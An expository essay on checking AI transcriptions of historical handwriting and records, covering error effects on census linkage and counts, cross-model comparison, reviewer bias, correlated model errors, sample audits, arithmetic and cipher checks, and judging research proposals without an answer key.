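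A district with many unusual names could also have low agreement, so Ghosh and colleagues compared about 740,000 people who lived on opposite sides of the same street but in different districts. These neighbours were similar in most respects, but different census takers had written down their names. The researchers linked these people to the 1930 census with eight methods. Going from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile of district legibility raised the number of links by 16 to 41%. It also lowered the share of links in which the parents' birthplaces did not match, a sign of a false link, by 12 to 23%.

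Ghosh and colleagues estimate that perfectly legible handwriting would let researchers link another 5 to 10% of the population. When the handwriting was poor, methods that require identical names lost the most links, while methods that compare how names sound or allow small differences in spelling lost fewer. A historian with an imperfect transcription can therefore recover some of the lost links by changing the linking method.

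### Effects on conclusions

The links in the 1940 experiment were almost perfectly accurate, which is reassuring, but matching a census with itself avoids a common source of false links because everyone's correct record is there to find. When the right Paul Coulter has died or emigrated, a program may link the boy to another man with a similar name. In *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2017) found that human reviewers rejected 15 to 37% of the links that widely used programs made in historical data. Abramitzky's team objects that Bailey and colleagues included an outdated way of standardising names and assumed that the reviewers were right. The true rate of false links probably varies a good deal between methods and sources.

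False links usually make relationships look weaker than they are. Suppose a son's income is 2% higher on average when his father's is 10% higher. If a fifth of the links join fathers to unrelated men, the estimate will fall to about 1.6%. Abramitzky and colleagues found little sign of this effect when they compared linking methods on the Iowa records. Most of their estimates were between 1.5% and 2%, whether people or programs had made the links.

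But this comparison tested linking methods, not transcriptions. Researchers would have to repeat the analysis with the Ancestry and FamilySearch versions to find out whether the choice of transcription matters. The difference could be small, since a wrong letter in a surname has no further effect once a program has made the correct link. An error in someone's income, however, directly affects the calculation.

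Missing links can also distort a conclusion. In the linked samples that Ghosh and colleagues examined, the share of Black people was only 45 to 78% of their share in the population the researchers were trying to link. Ghosh and colleagues don't attribute this gap to handwriting, and other causes are likely. Researchers can give more weight to the Black people they linked, but they may differ from those the researchers could not link.

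Some direct evidence suggests that machine transcription can be good enough for statistical work. Griesshaber and Streb's *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* cites a 2025 study by Bäcker-Peral and colleagues, who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to read historical tables. Regressions on the resulting data were "statistically indistinguishable" from regressions on a version made by hand. This is a good result for models that are now old. But an analysis with wide margins of error can give this result even when the data contain many mistakes, and the result doesn't show that every figure in a table was right.

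### Counting words and events

Counts are safest when the error rate stays the same throughout a collection. Suppose a seven-letter word occurs 1,000 times in an office's letters in each of two decades, but a clerk with worse handwriting takes over at the start of the second. If the CER is 1% for the first decade and 5% for the second, an exact search will find the word about 932 times and then 698 times. The historian will see a fall of a quarter, even though the word was used equally often in both decades. A larger collection wouldn't help, because letters from the second decade would still have the higher error rate.

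Older recognisers often produce garbled words that match nothing, so their errors tend to make counts too low. Vision-language models can also make counts too high, because they sometimes replace one real word or name with another. Rare events are the most affected, proportionally. Suppose 100 of 100,000 death records give cholera as the cause, and a model wrongly writes "cholera" in one of every thousand other records. The cholera count would roughly double. The same error rate would add only about 80 deaths to a cause that killed 20,000 people.

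Researchers still know little about how often such errors change historians' findings. Gardella and colleagues point out that most research on the later use of transcriptions concerns traditional software, whose errors are mainly misread, missing or extra characters. Repushko and Chepel mention several such studies of printed text, including Hill and Hengchen's on eighteenth-century print, and agree with them that the harm depends on the task. Repushko and Chepel's own experiment and the one by Jaud's team also used errors typical of traditional software, while the 1940 census comparison measured human errors.

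Garbled and believable errors could affect record linkage very differently. A garbled surname usually matches nobody, so the person drops out of the study, while a believable but wrong surname may match a stranger and create a false link. Low error rates limit the number of these errors, but the thresholds from the papyrus experiment can't show how much harm each one does.

### Why the Lighthouse archive kept its old transcripts

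Some archives have had to choose between the two kinds of error without this evidence. The University of South Carolina is building a chatbot that answers questions about the civil rights movement from its digital collections. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lighthouse* that they began with the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper publisher and political organiser. In 2018 the university had used ABBYY FineReader, a conventional recogniser, to transcribe about 19,500 documents from this collection. Many were handwritten, and the transcripts contained serious errors, including one of a printed page that had only two words.

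The team tried vision-language models on handwritten historical documents and found the results fluent and mostly accurate, but less reliable for the names of people, places and organisations. It kept the old transcripts because it considered losing information better than inventing it. It then removed duplicates and transcripts with too little recognisable text, and corrected common errors in the rest. This cleaning shortened the text by about 16%.

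The choice makes some sense for a chatbot. One version of Lighthouse uses a language model trained on the transcripts and answers without citing a source. If a transcript put the wrong person at a meeting, the chatbot could repeat the claim, and the reader would have no page to check.

However, *Lighthouse* doesn't name the models in the pilot or give their error rates, so it is hard to judge whether the old transcripts really were safer. They may contain even fewer correct names, and their errors may just be easier to see. Cleaning could also introduce false names. The team trained its spelling corrector on Wikipedia articles about Southern and civil rights history, so the corrector might change an obscure local activist's name to a famous person's.

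Leaving out unreadable transcripts also has a drawback. Conventional software does worst on handwriting, so the chatbot probably has less information about McCray's handwritten letters than about his typed ones. For a search tool that shows the original image beside each result, the newer transcripts would probably be the better choice, because a historian could dismiss a false match in a minute, while a letter missing from the index might stay unread.

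## Checking transcriptions when no reader can settle the answer

A historian can dismiss a false match by opening the image, but nobody has time to do that for every word of a large transcription. A useful check must identify the words most likely to be wrong, or at least estimate the number of errors. Researchers can test a check by comparing its results with a reference transcription, but in ordinary use there is no reference, and the person reviewing a doubtful word may be unable to read it either.

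### Comparing three models' transcriptions

The most detailed trial on historical handwriting is in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, where Humphries tests cross-model comparison, which means comparing several models' transcriptions and sending the differences to a person. Humphries used Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of the fifty English pages as a baseline and had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe the same images. A program flagged every place where either differed from the baseline.

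The baseline had 139 errors in 10,060 words, not counting capitals and punctuation. The comparison produced 374 flags, of which 106 (28%) were real errors, so it caught 76% of the baseline's errors. A reviewer would check three or four flags to find each error, while someone proofreading the whole text would read about 72 words per error.

Correcting all 106 errors brought the modified WER to 0.33% and the modified CER to 0.23%. The strict WER fell much less, from 4.42% to 3.53%, because most of the errors it counts are in capitals and punctuation. Someone preparing a diplomatic edition would still have to find about 350 wrong words.

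Humphries earlier improved transcriptions by asking one model to correct another's. This no longer works with the newest models, which introduce about as many errors as they fix. Using the models only to identify where their transcriptions differ avoids this problem, because a person makes the corrections.

The comparison missed 33 errors, in which all three models had given the same wrong reading. About a third were corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer wrote "Mooss". Another third were page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, where the question was often whether to write "pow[er]", "pow" or "[illegible]". The rest were three misread dates or numbers, two small insertions and five small deletions. Humphries considers none of the 33 significant. That is fair for "Moose", but a wrong date could matter a great deal to someone using the letter.

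These counts are small. If errors occur independently, a count of 33 is consistent with a long-run average of about 23 to 46 in samples of this size. The real range is wider because errors cluster on difficult pages.

Humphries also found no invented text, and concludes that models no longer invent text more often than once in 10,000 words. But a sample of this size rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 3,300 words. At that rate, a collection of a million words would still contain about 300 instances of invented text.

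The method also needs at least two good models. A commenter on the post who works with Polish handwriting found that no other company's model came close to Gemini, so could only compare one Gemini model with another. Adding a much weaker model would not help, because most of the flags would mark that model's mistakes. Cross-model comparison is therefore easiest to use on clear English hands, where the transcriptions were already good.

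### How accurate the reviewer has to be

The corrected error rates hold only if the reviewer gets every flag right. Humphries checked the flags against the page images, but the team already had a reference transcription of the same pages. The trial doesn't show how often a reviewer without a reference transcription would choose correctly.

This matters because 268 of the flags were false alarms, and each gave the reviewer a chance to replace a correct word with a wrong one. The table starts from the baseline's 139 errors and assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on false alarms and real errors.

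| Reviewer's accuracy | Real errors left uncorrected | Correct words spoiled | Errors in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| 95% | 5 | 13 | 51 |
| 90% | 11 | 27 | 71 |
| 80% | 21 | 54 | 108 |
| 70% | 32 | 80 | 145 |

If the reviewer's accuracy is below about 72%, the review makes the transcription worse. An experienced reader of eighteenth-century English would probably do much better than that on these pages, since many of the flagged words must be easy to check, but a student working on an abbreviated court roll might not.

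Some flagged disagreements have no single right answer. "Pow[er]" and "pow" could both be correct under different conventions, so Humphries's reasoning that at least one model must be wrong when two disagree about a word doesn't always hold. If the last digit of a year could be a 5 or a 6, both models are wrong to present their reading as certain, and the reviewer needs a way to record the doubt.

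The correct reading can also be missing from the choices. Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, describes a system for fifteenth-century English court rolls in which a model lists alternative readings of doubtful names for an expert to consider. In one case, the list omitted the correct name, Calney. The same transcription also changed a dispute about a bullock into one about goods in general. A reviewer who only chose among the suggested names would have got the name wrong and never checked the description of the dispute.

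### Whether a machine's reading sways the reviewer

A person who has just read "1765" on the screen may find it easier to see a 5 in the manuscript. Research on handwriting offers little evidence of how large this effect is, but a medical study suggests it could be large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the grades were correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

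Grading a mammogram takes judgement that reading a clearly written word doesn't, so reviewers of transcriptions would probably resist a wrong suggestion more often than the radiologists did. The tasks are more alike when the word is faint or ambiguous. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions in the radiology study but left it large, so hiring a palaeographer may not remove it.

Projects can reduce the machine's influence on reviewers by having them transcribe the page before they see its output. In *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of hard-to-read text in photographs and video, an expert transcribed the images instead of editing GPT-5's transcription. The two versions matched exactly for 80% of the video items, with an average word error rate of 6.5%. This agreement is better evidence of accuracy than it would have been if the expert had corrected GPT-5's draft.

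Retyping a whole page takes a long time, but 374 flagged words are manageable. The program could show an image of the line and reveal the models' readings of the flagged word only after the reviewer enters their own. To measure the effect, an archive could give half its reviewers this display and the other half the usual one, on pages with a carefully checked reference.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

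Humphries chose models from two companies because different designs and training data should lead to different mistakes. The mistakes differed enough for the comparison to catch some errors, but they were far from independent. If the two other models each got 3% of words wrong at random, both would be wrong on about 0.1 of the baseline's 139 errors. Instead, both were wrong on at least 33, and they made the same mistake each time.

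Different models can make the same mistakes, partly because a stained or badly written word is hard for every reader. Models have also learned from much of the same text, so they tend to predict similar words. For example, models from different companies all treat "Moose" as more probable than "Mooss".

Larger studies of language models have found the same tendency in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, which is a reason to be wary of comparing two Gemini models. More accurate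 models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, design.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high agreement alone doesn't show that models are alike. Goel's team therefore subtracted the agreement they would expect from the models' accuracy alone, much as Cohen's kappa subtracts agreement expected by chance. Among 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were still more alike, including when the models came from different developers.

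Neither study tested transcription. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a model can misread a word in hundreds of ways, so the percentages don't apply to transcription. The trend probably still holds, at least for errors in which the model substitutes a likelier word, because better models predict likely words more accurately. If so, comparing models' transcriptions may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, even as the total number of errors falls.

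Voting among models is a poor response to this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so a human expert who looked at the differences might have found many of the correct answers that the vote discarded. This supports Humphries's decision to send the differences to a person.

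Some evidence does support using agreement between models to check machine-read text. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) proposes this method on the idea that models converge on correct readings but make different errors. When *OCR-Quality* (2025) tested it for grading transcriptions, it had an overall F1 score of 48.0 out of 100, compared with 36.1 to 40.0 for single models acting as judges. It was particularly good at recognising transcriptions of middling quality, but the judges did better on another grade, and 48.0 is still a low score.

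These results are compatible. Most errors may well differ from model to model, so disagreement is a good reason to check a word. But once someone has corrected those errors, the ones left are those the models share, so agreement is a much weaker reason to think a word is right.

Running the same model twice is an even cheaper and weaker check. To prepare training data, Isom had Claude transcribe each group of lines twice. The program excluded any line on which the two runs differed by more than about 5% of characters, or on which both differed greatly from an older recogniser's text. This is a reasonable way to remove doubtful lines from a training set, but it misses every error that the model makes consistently. Gemini 3's ten transcriptions of Humphries and Leddy's pages were almost identical, so comparing them would reveal few errors.

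### Estimating how many errors everyone missed

Humphries knew that 33 errors remained because the team had a reference. Without one, a project can estimate the number by having two people check the same text independently and counting how many errors both of them find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

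Suppose the first checker finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second checker found half of the first checker's errors, so the second checker probably finds about half of all errors. If 50 is half, there are about 100 in total:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each checker found, and m is the number both found. Together they found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain. With counts this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 84 to 116, leaving about 4 to 36 unfound.

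The larger problem is that some errors are easier to notice than others. Imagine a text with 50 obvious errors and 150 subtle ones, where each checker notices 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 60 errors, and about 42 of these are found by both. The formula gives an estimated total of 86 errors. The checkers have found 78 between them, so they would conclude that about 8 remain, when 122 do.

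Fluent wrong words are subtle errors of this kind, so the estimate will usually be too low for a vision-language model's transcription and is more useful as a minimum. A project that gets an estimate of 20 missed errors can be fairly sure that the text needs more work, but an estimate of 2 is little reassurance. Using two models as the checkers makes the underestimate worse, because neither can flag an error it shares with the baseline.

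A project can also plant errors in the text and count how many the checkers find. If they catch 40 of 50, their detection rate for similar errors is about 80%. The planted errors should therefore resemble the model's real ones, such as "Votes" for "Vetos" or one believable surname for another. The project must keep a list of the planted errors so that it can remove any the checkers miss.

### Confidence scores and quality predictions

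Most recognisers give each word or character a confidence score, which estimates how likely the reading is to be right. *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?* (Bubula, Baierer and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores with measured word error rates for several recognisers of printed text. It found the scores a useful indicator of quality and explored combining them with reference transcriptions on almost five million pages from 1456 to 2000.

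At that scale, a library mostly needs to know which volumes to process again. A confidence score that is right on average is enough for that, but it is less helpful for deciding about a single word. Nine out of ten words scored at 90% confidence should be right, but this often fails when the material differs from the training examples. A recogniser trained mainly on English can read a French page fairly accurately and still report low confidence because the words are unfamiliar.

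Another problem with a vision-language model's confidence is that the probability it gives a word depends on how well the word fits the language, as well as on the ink. In the earlier example of the worn word "Antient", odds of 20 to 3 for the wrong spelling would mean 87% confidence in it. The errors that read most naturally may therefore get some of the highest scores.

Clérice (2022), in *Ground-truth Free Evaluation of HTR*, tried to predict the quality of a transcription from its text alone. For modern languages, a program can count how many words appear in a dictionary, but medieval spelling varies too much for this to work. One collection of Old French has 36 forms of "cheval" (horse). Clérice instead trained neural networks to sort lines into four classes by character error rate (CER): good (under 10%), acceptable (10 to 25%), bad (25 to 50%) and very bad (50% or more).

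The networks needed many bad transcriptions to learn from. Earlier researchers had made these with rules, such as turning "rn" into "m". Clérice stopped training several recognisers early and ran them on manuscripts that already had reference transcriptions. This produced about 323,000 lines with realistic errors and known error rates.

One of the best networks recognised 94% of the very bad lines but only 38% of the good ones. Of the lines it labelled good, 67% were good. Most of its mistakes were between neighbouring classes, where the boundaries are rather arbitrary, since six wrong characters in a line of fifty are enough to make it "acceptable" instead of "good". Clérice then used the network on samples from about 1,800 manuscripts, and most of the lines it labelled good looked correct or nearly correct.

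The method works well for finding manuscripts that a recogniser can't read, so that a library can leave them out or have people transcribe some pages for training. It can't confirm that a transcription is good, because it never compares the text with the image. The networks were trained on correct transcriptions and the garbled errors of traditional recognisers, so they would probably rate Gemini's invented legal Latin as good because it looks like the correct transcriptions.

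### Auditing a sample

An audit avoids this weakness because a person compares part of the text with the manuscript. *CoMMA, a Large-scale Corpus of Multilingual Medieval Archives* (Clérice, Gabay and colleagues, 2026) presents transcriptions of more than 23,000 manuscripts in Latin and Old French, which at about 2.5 billion words are too long for anyone to proofread in full. According to *32000 medieval manuscripts transcribed using ai* (2026), the team checked three consecutive lines in each of 670 manuscripts and found an error rate of 9.7%. Some errors came from manuscripts older than the training material, and others from difficult hands, especially cursive ones.

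Taking the 2,010 lines from 670 manuscripts was sensible, because quality varies more between scribes than between lines by the same scribe. The same number of lines from twenty manuscripts would have given a much less reliable average. If manuscripts' error rates typically differ from the average by ten percentage points, the average from 670 randomly chosen manuscripts should be accurate to within about one point.

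The audit provides little information about any one manuscript, however. If 12 of the perhaps 120 characters in three lines are wrong, the manuscript's true CER could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%, even if those lines are typical of the rest. In the *Dataset Card for CoMMA JSON-L*, Clérice advises users to measure the CER on the part of the corpus they plan to study, and warns that transcriptions of cursive scripts and Beneventan, a southern Italian script, have more errors than those of the clearer book hands.

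Historians can check the details they care about instead of measuring accuracy across all characters. Someone building a table of dates could check 300 of them at random. If all are right, the error rate for dates is probably below 1%, by the same reasoning that applied to invented text. A passage of 300 words would contain only a handful of dates, too few to give a useful estimate of that rate.

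An auditor's mistakes distort the result in the same way that mistakes in a reference transcription do. Where experts dispute a reading, the audit records only one expert's opinion, and examining the same marks again is unlikely to help.

### Evidence from outside the handwriting

Sometimes a second copy of the text exists. English parishes, for instance, sent yearly copies of their registers to the bishop, so a date blotted in one may be clear in the other. El Jamiy and colleagues built part of their dataset from thirteen copies of the same astronomical chapter, made between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries, so that researchers can study where they differ.

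If twelve of thirteen scribes copied from one faulty manuscript, or from each other, all twelve copies will repeat its mistake, and the one copy from another line may be right. Editors therefore can't treat the copies as independent evidence, and they try to work out which manuscripts descend from which before weighing the readings. Models that learned from the same text raise the same difficulty, but it is much harder to reconstruct how they are related.

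Account books contain a different kind of evidence, because their numbers have to agree. Generative History's *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* describes a merchant's daybook kept in Albany, New York, in 1758. One entry reads "To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1". The price is 1 shilling and 4 pence, the total is 19 shillings and 1 penny, and the clerk gave no unit for the 145. A then-unreleased Google model transcribed the 145 as "14 lb 5 oz".

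The arithmetic supports this. There were 12 pence in a shilling, so the price was 16 pence and the total 229 pence. If the price was for a pound of 16 ounces, the sugar cost a penny an ounce, and 229 pence bought 229 ounces, which is exactly 14 pounds 5 ounces. At the same price, 145 pounds would have cost £9 13s 4d.

Humphries, who wrote the post, saw this as a sign of reasoning. But there is only one result, because hundreds of attempts to get the unreleased model again for this page failed. A small mark above the 1 may also stand for pounds, which would have given the model a hint. The check works however the model reached its answer, because anyone can do the sum. The output is still a poor diplomatic transcription, since the clerk wrote neither "lb" nor "oz" after the digits. An editor would keep "145" in the text and put the weight in a note.

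Arithmetic can also settle an unclear digit. A typical entry from the period records 30 gallons of rum at 4 shillings and 6 pence, for £6 15s. If the 3 were badly formed and a model read it as an 8, the total would have to be £18, which doesn't match the entry. A program could run this test on every line of an account book and flag the lines that fail, without a reader having to recognise the digit.

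A line that fails the arithmetic check may still be transcribed correctly, because clerks rounded figures and made mistakes. A model given the rule that figures should add up may also change a digit to make the total fit, in which case a matching total is not evidence that the transcription is correct. It is safer to have the model transcribe the page first and leave the arithmetic to a separate program. Most names and many dates cannot be checked by arithmetic.

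Ciphers offer a stronger test of the same kind. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026) that people using general AI models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. People who have never seen the original key can check a solution by applying the proposed key to the rest of the message. If the message is long enough, a wrong key will almost always produce nonsense.

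The test fails when a message is so short that several keys produce sensible text. It also fails for parts of a cipher that occur only once. If a code number stands for a particular general and appears only once, the solver has to guess the name from context, as a reader does with an unclear surname.

Entrants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a prize competition launched in 2023, used X-ray scans and machine learning to find ink inside papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 had turned to charcoal. Nobody could unroll the scrolls to check the results. That year, two entrants, Luke Farritor and Youssef Nader, separately recovered the Greek word for purple from the same patch of papyrus, and papyrologists read the resulting images independently.

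The readings are convincing largely because the software and the papyrologists did separate tasks. The software detected traces of ink without any information about Greek, so it was very unlikely to produce Greek words by accident. The papyrologists, who supplied the knowledge of Greek, could still fill a damaged gap with the wrong word, as Mommsen did, but they could not have influenced where the software found ink. A vision-language model does both tasks at once, so its fluent output is weaker evidence that the words are on the page.

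### Judging research proposals with no answer key

Expert judgement is also the only available standard for some work that AI systems now do outside the archive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research. It uses 92 pairs of proposals, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Baig's team estimates that human researchers match these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

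With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The model is probably worse than the researchers at predicting these preferences, but the test is too small to show that it is better than guessing. Based on the researchers' own rate, two of them would choose the same proposal only about 65% of the time if they depart from the labels independently.

To raise agreement, the team had researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Both steps are reasonable ways to remove carelessness and misunderstanding, and both have parallels in transcription. But discussion can also lead a doubtful researcher to adopt a colleague's view, which raises agreement even if the colleague is wrong. Selecting for confidence leaves out the hardest cases, as does testing only on lines that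 two volunteers transcribed identically. Agreement on research proposals in general is therefore probably lower than 77%.

A score against such labels becomes harder to interpret as models improve. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark because automating safety research would require models to evaluate ideas well. But a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

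Using several models as judges wouldn't solve this. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models judged whether later research had resolved questions in astronomy. Kappa was only 0.17 between two human readers but 0.60 between two leading models from different companies, which gave the same label in 67 of 90 cases. Every model agreed with an expert slightly more than the other human reader did, but the two leading models agreed far more with each other. The study attributes part of the human disagreement to instructions that didn't specify how sceptical a reader should be, and that part resembles a difference in transcription conventions.

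Unlike most contested readings, research proposals can be tested by carrying them out. A team could fund a random selection of proposals, including some that the experts rejected, and compare the results. This would be slow and expensive, and less conclusive than the price of the sugar. A good proposal can fail through bad luck or poor execution, and experts may disagree again about whether the results were worthwhile.
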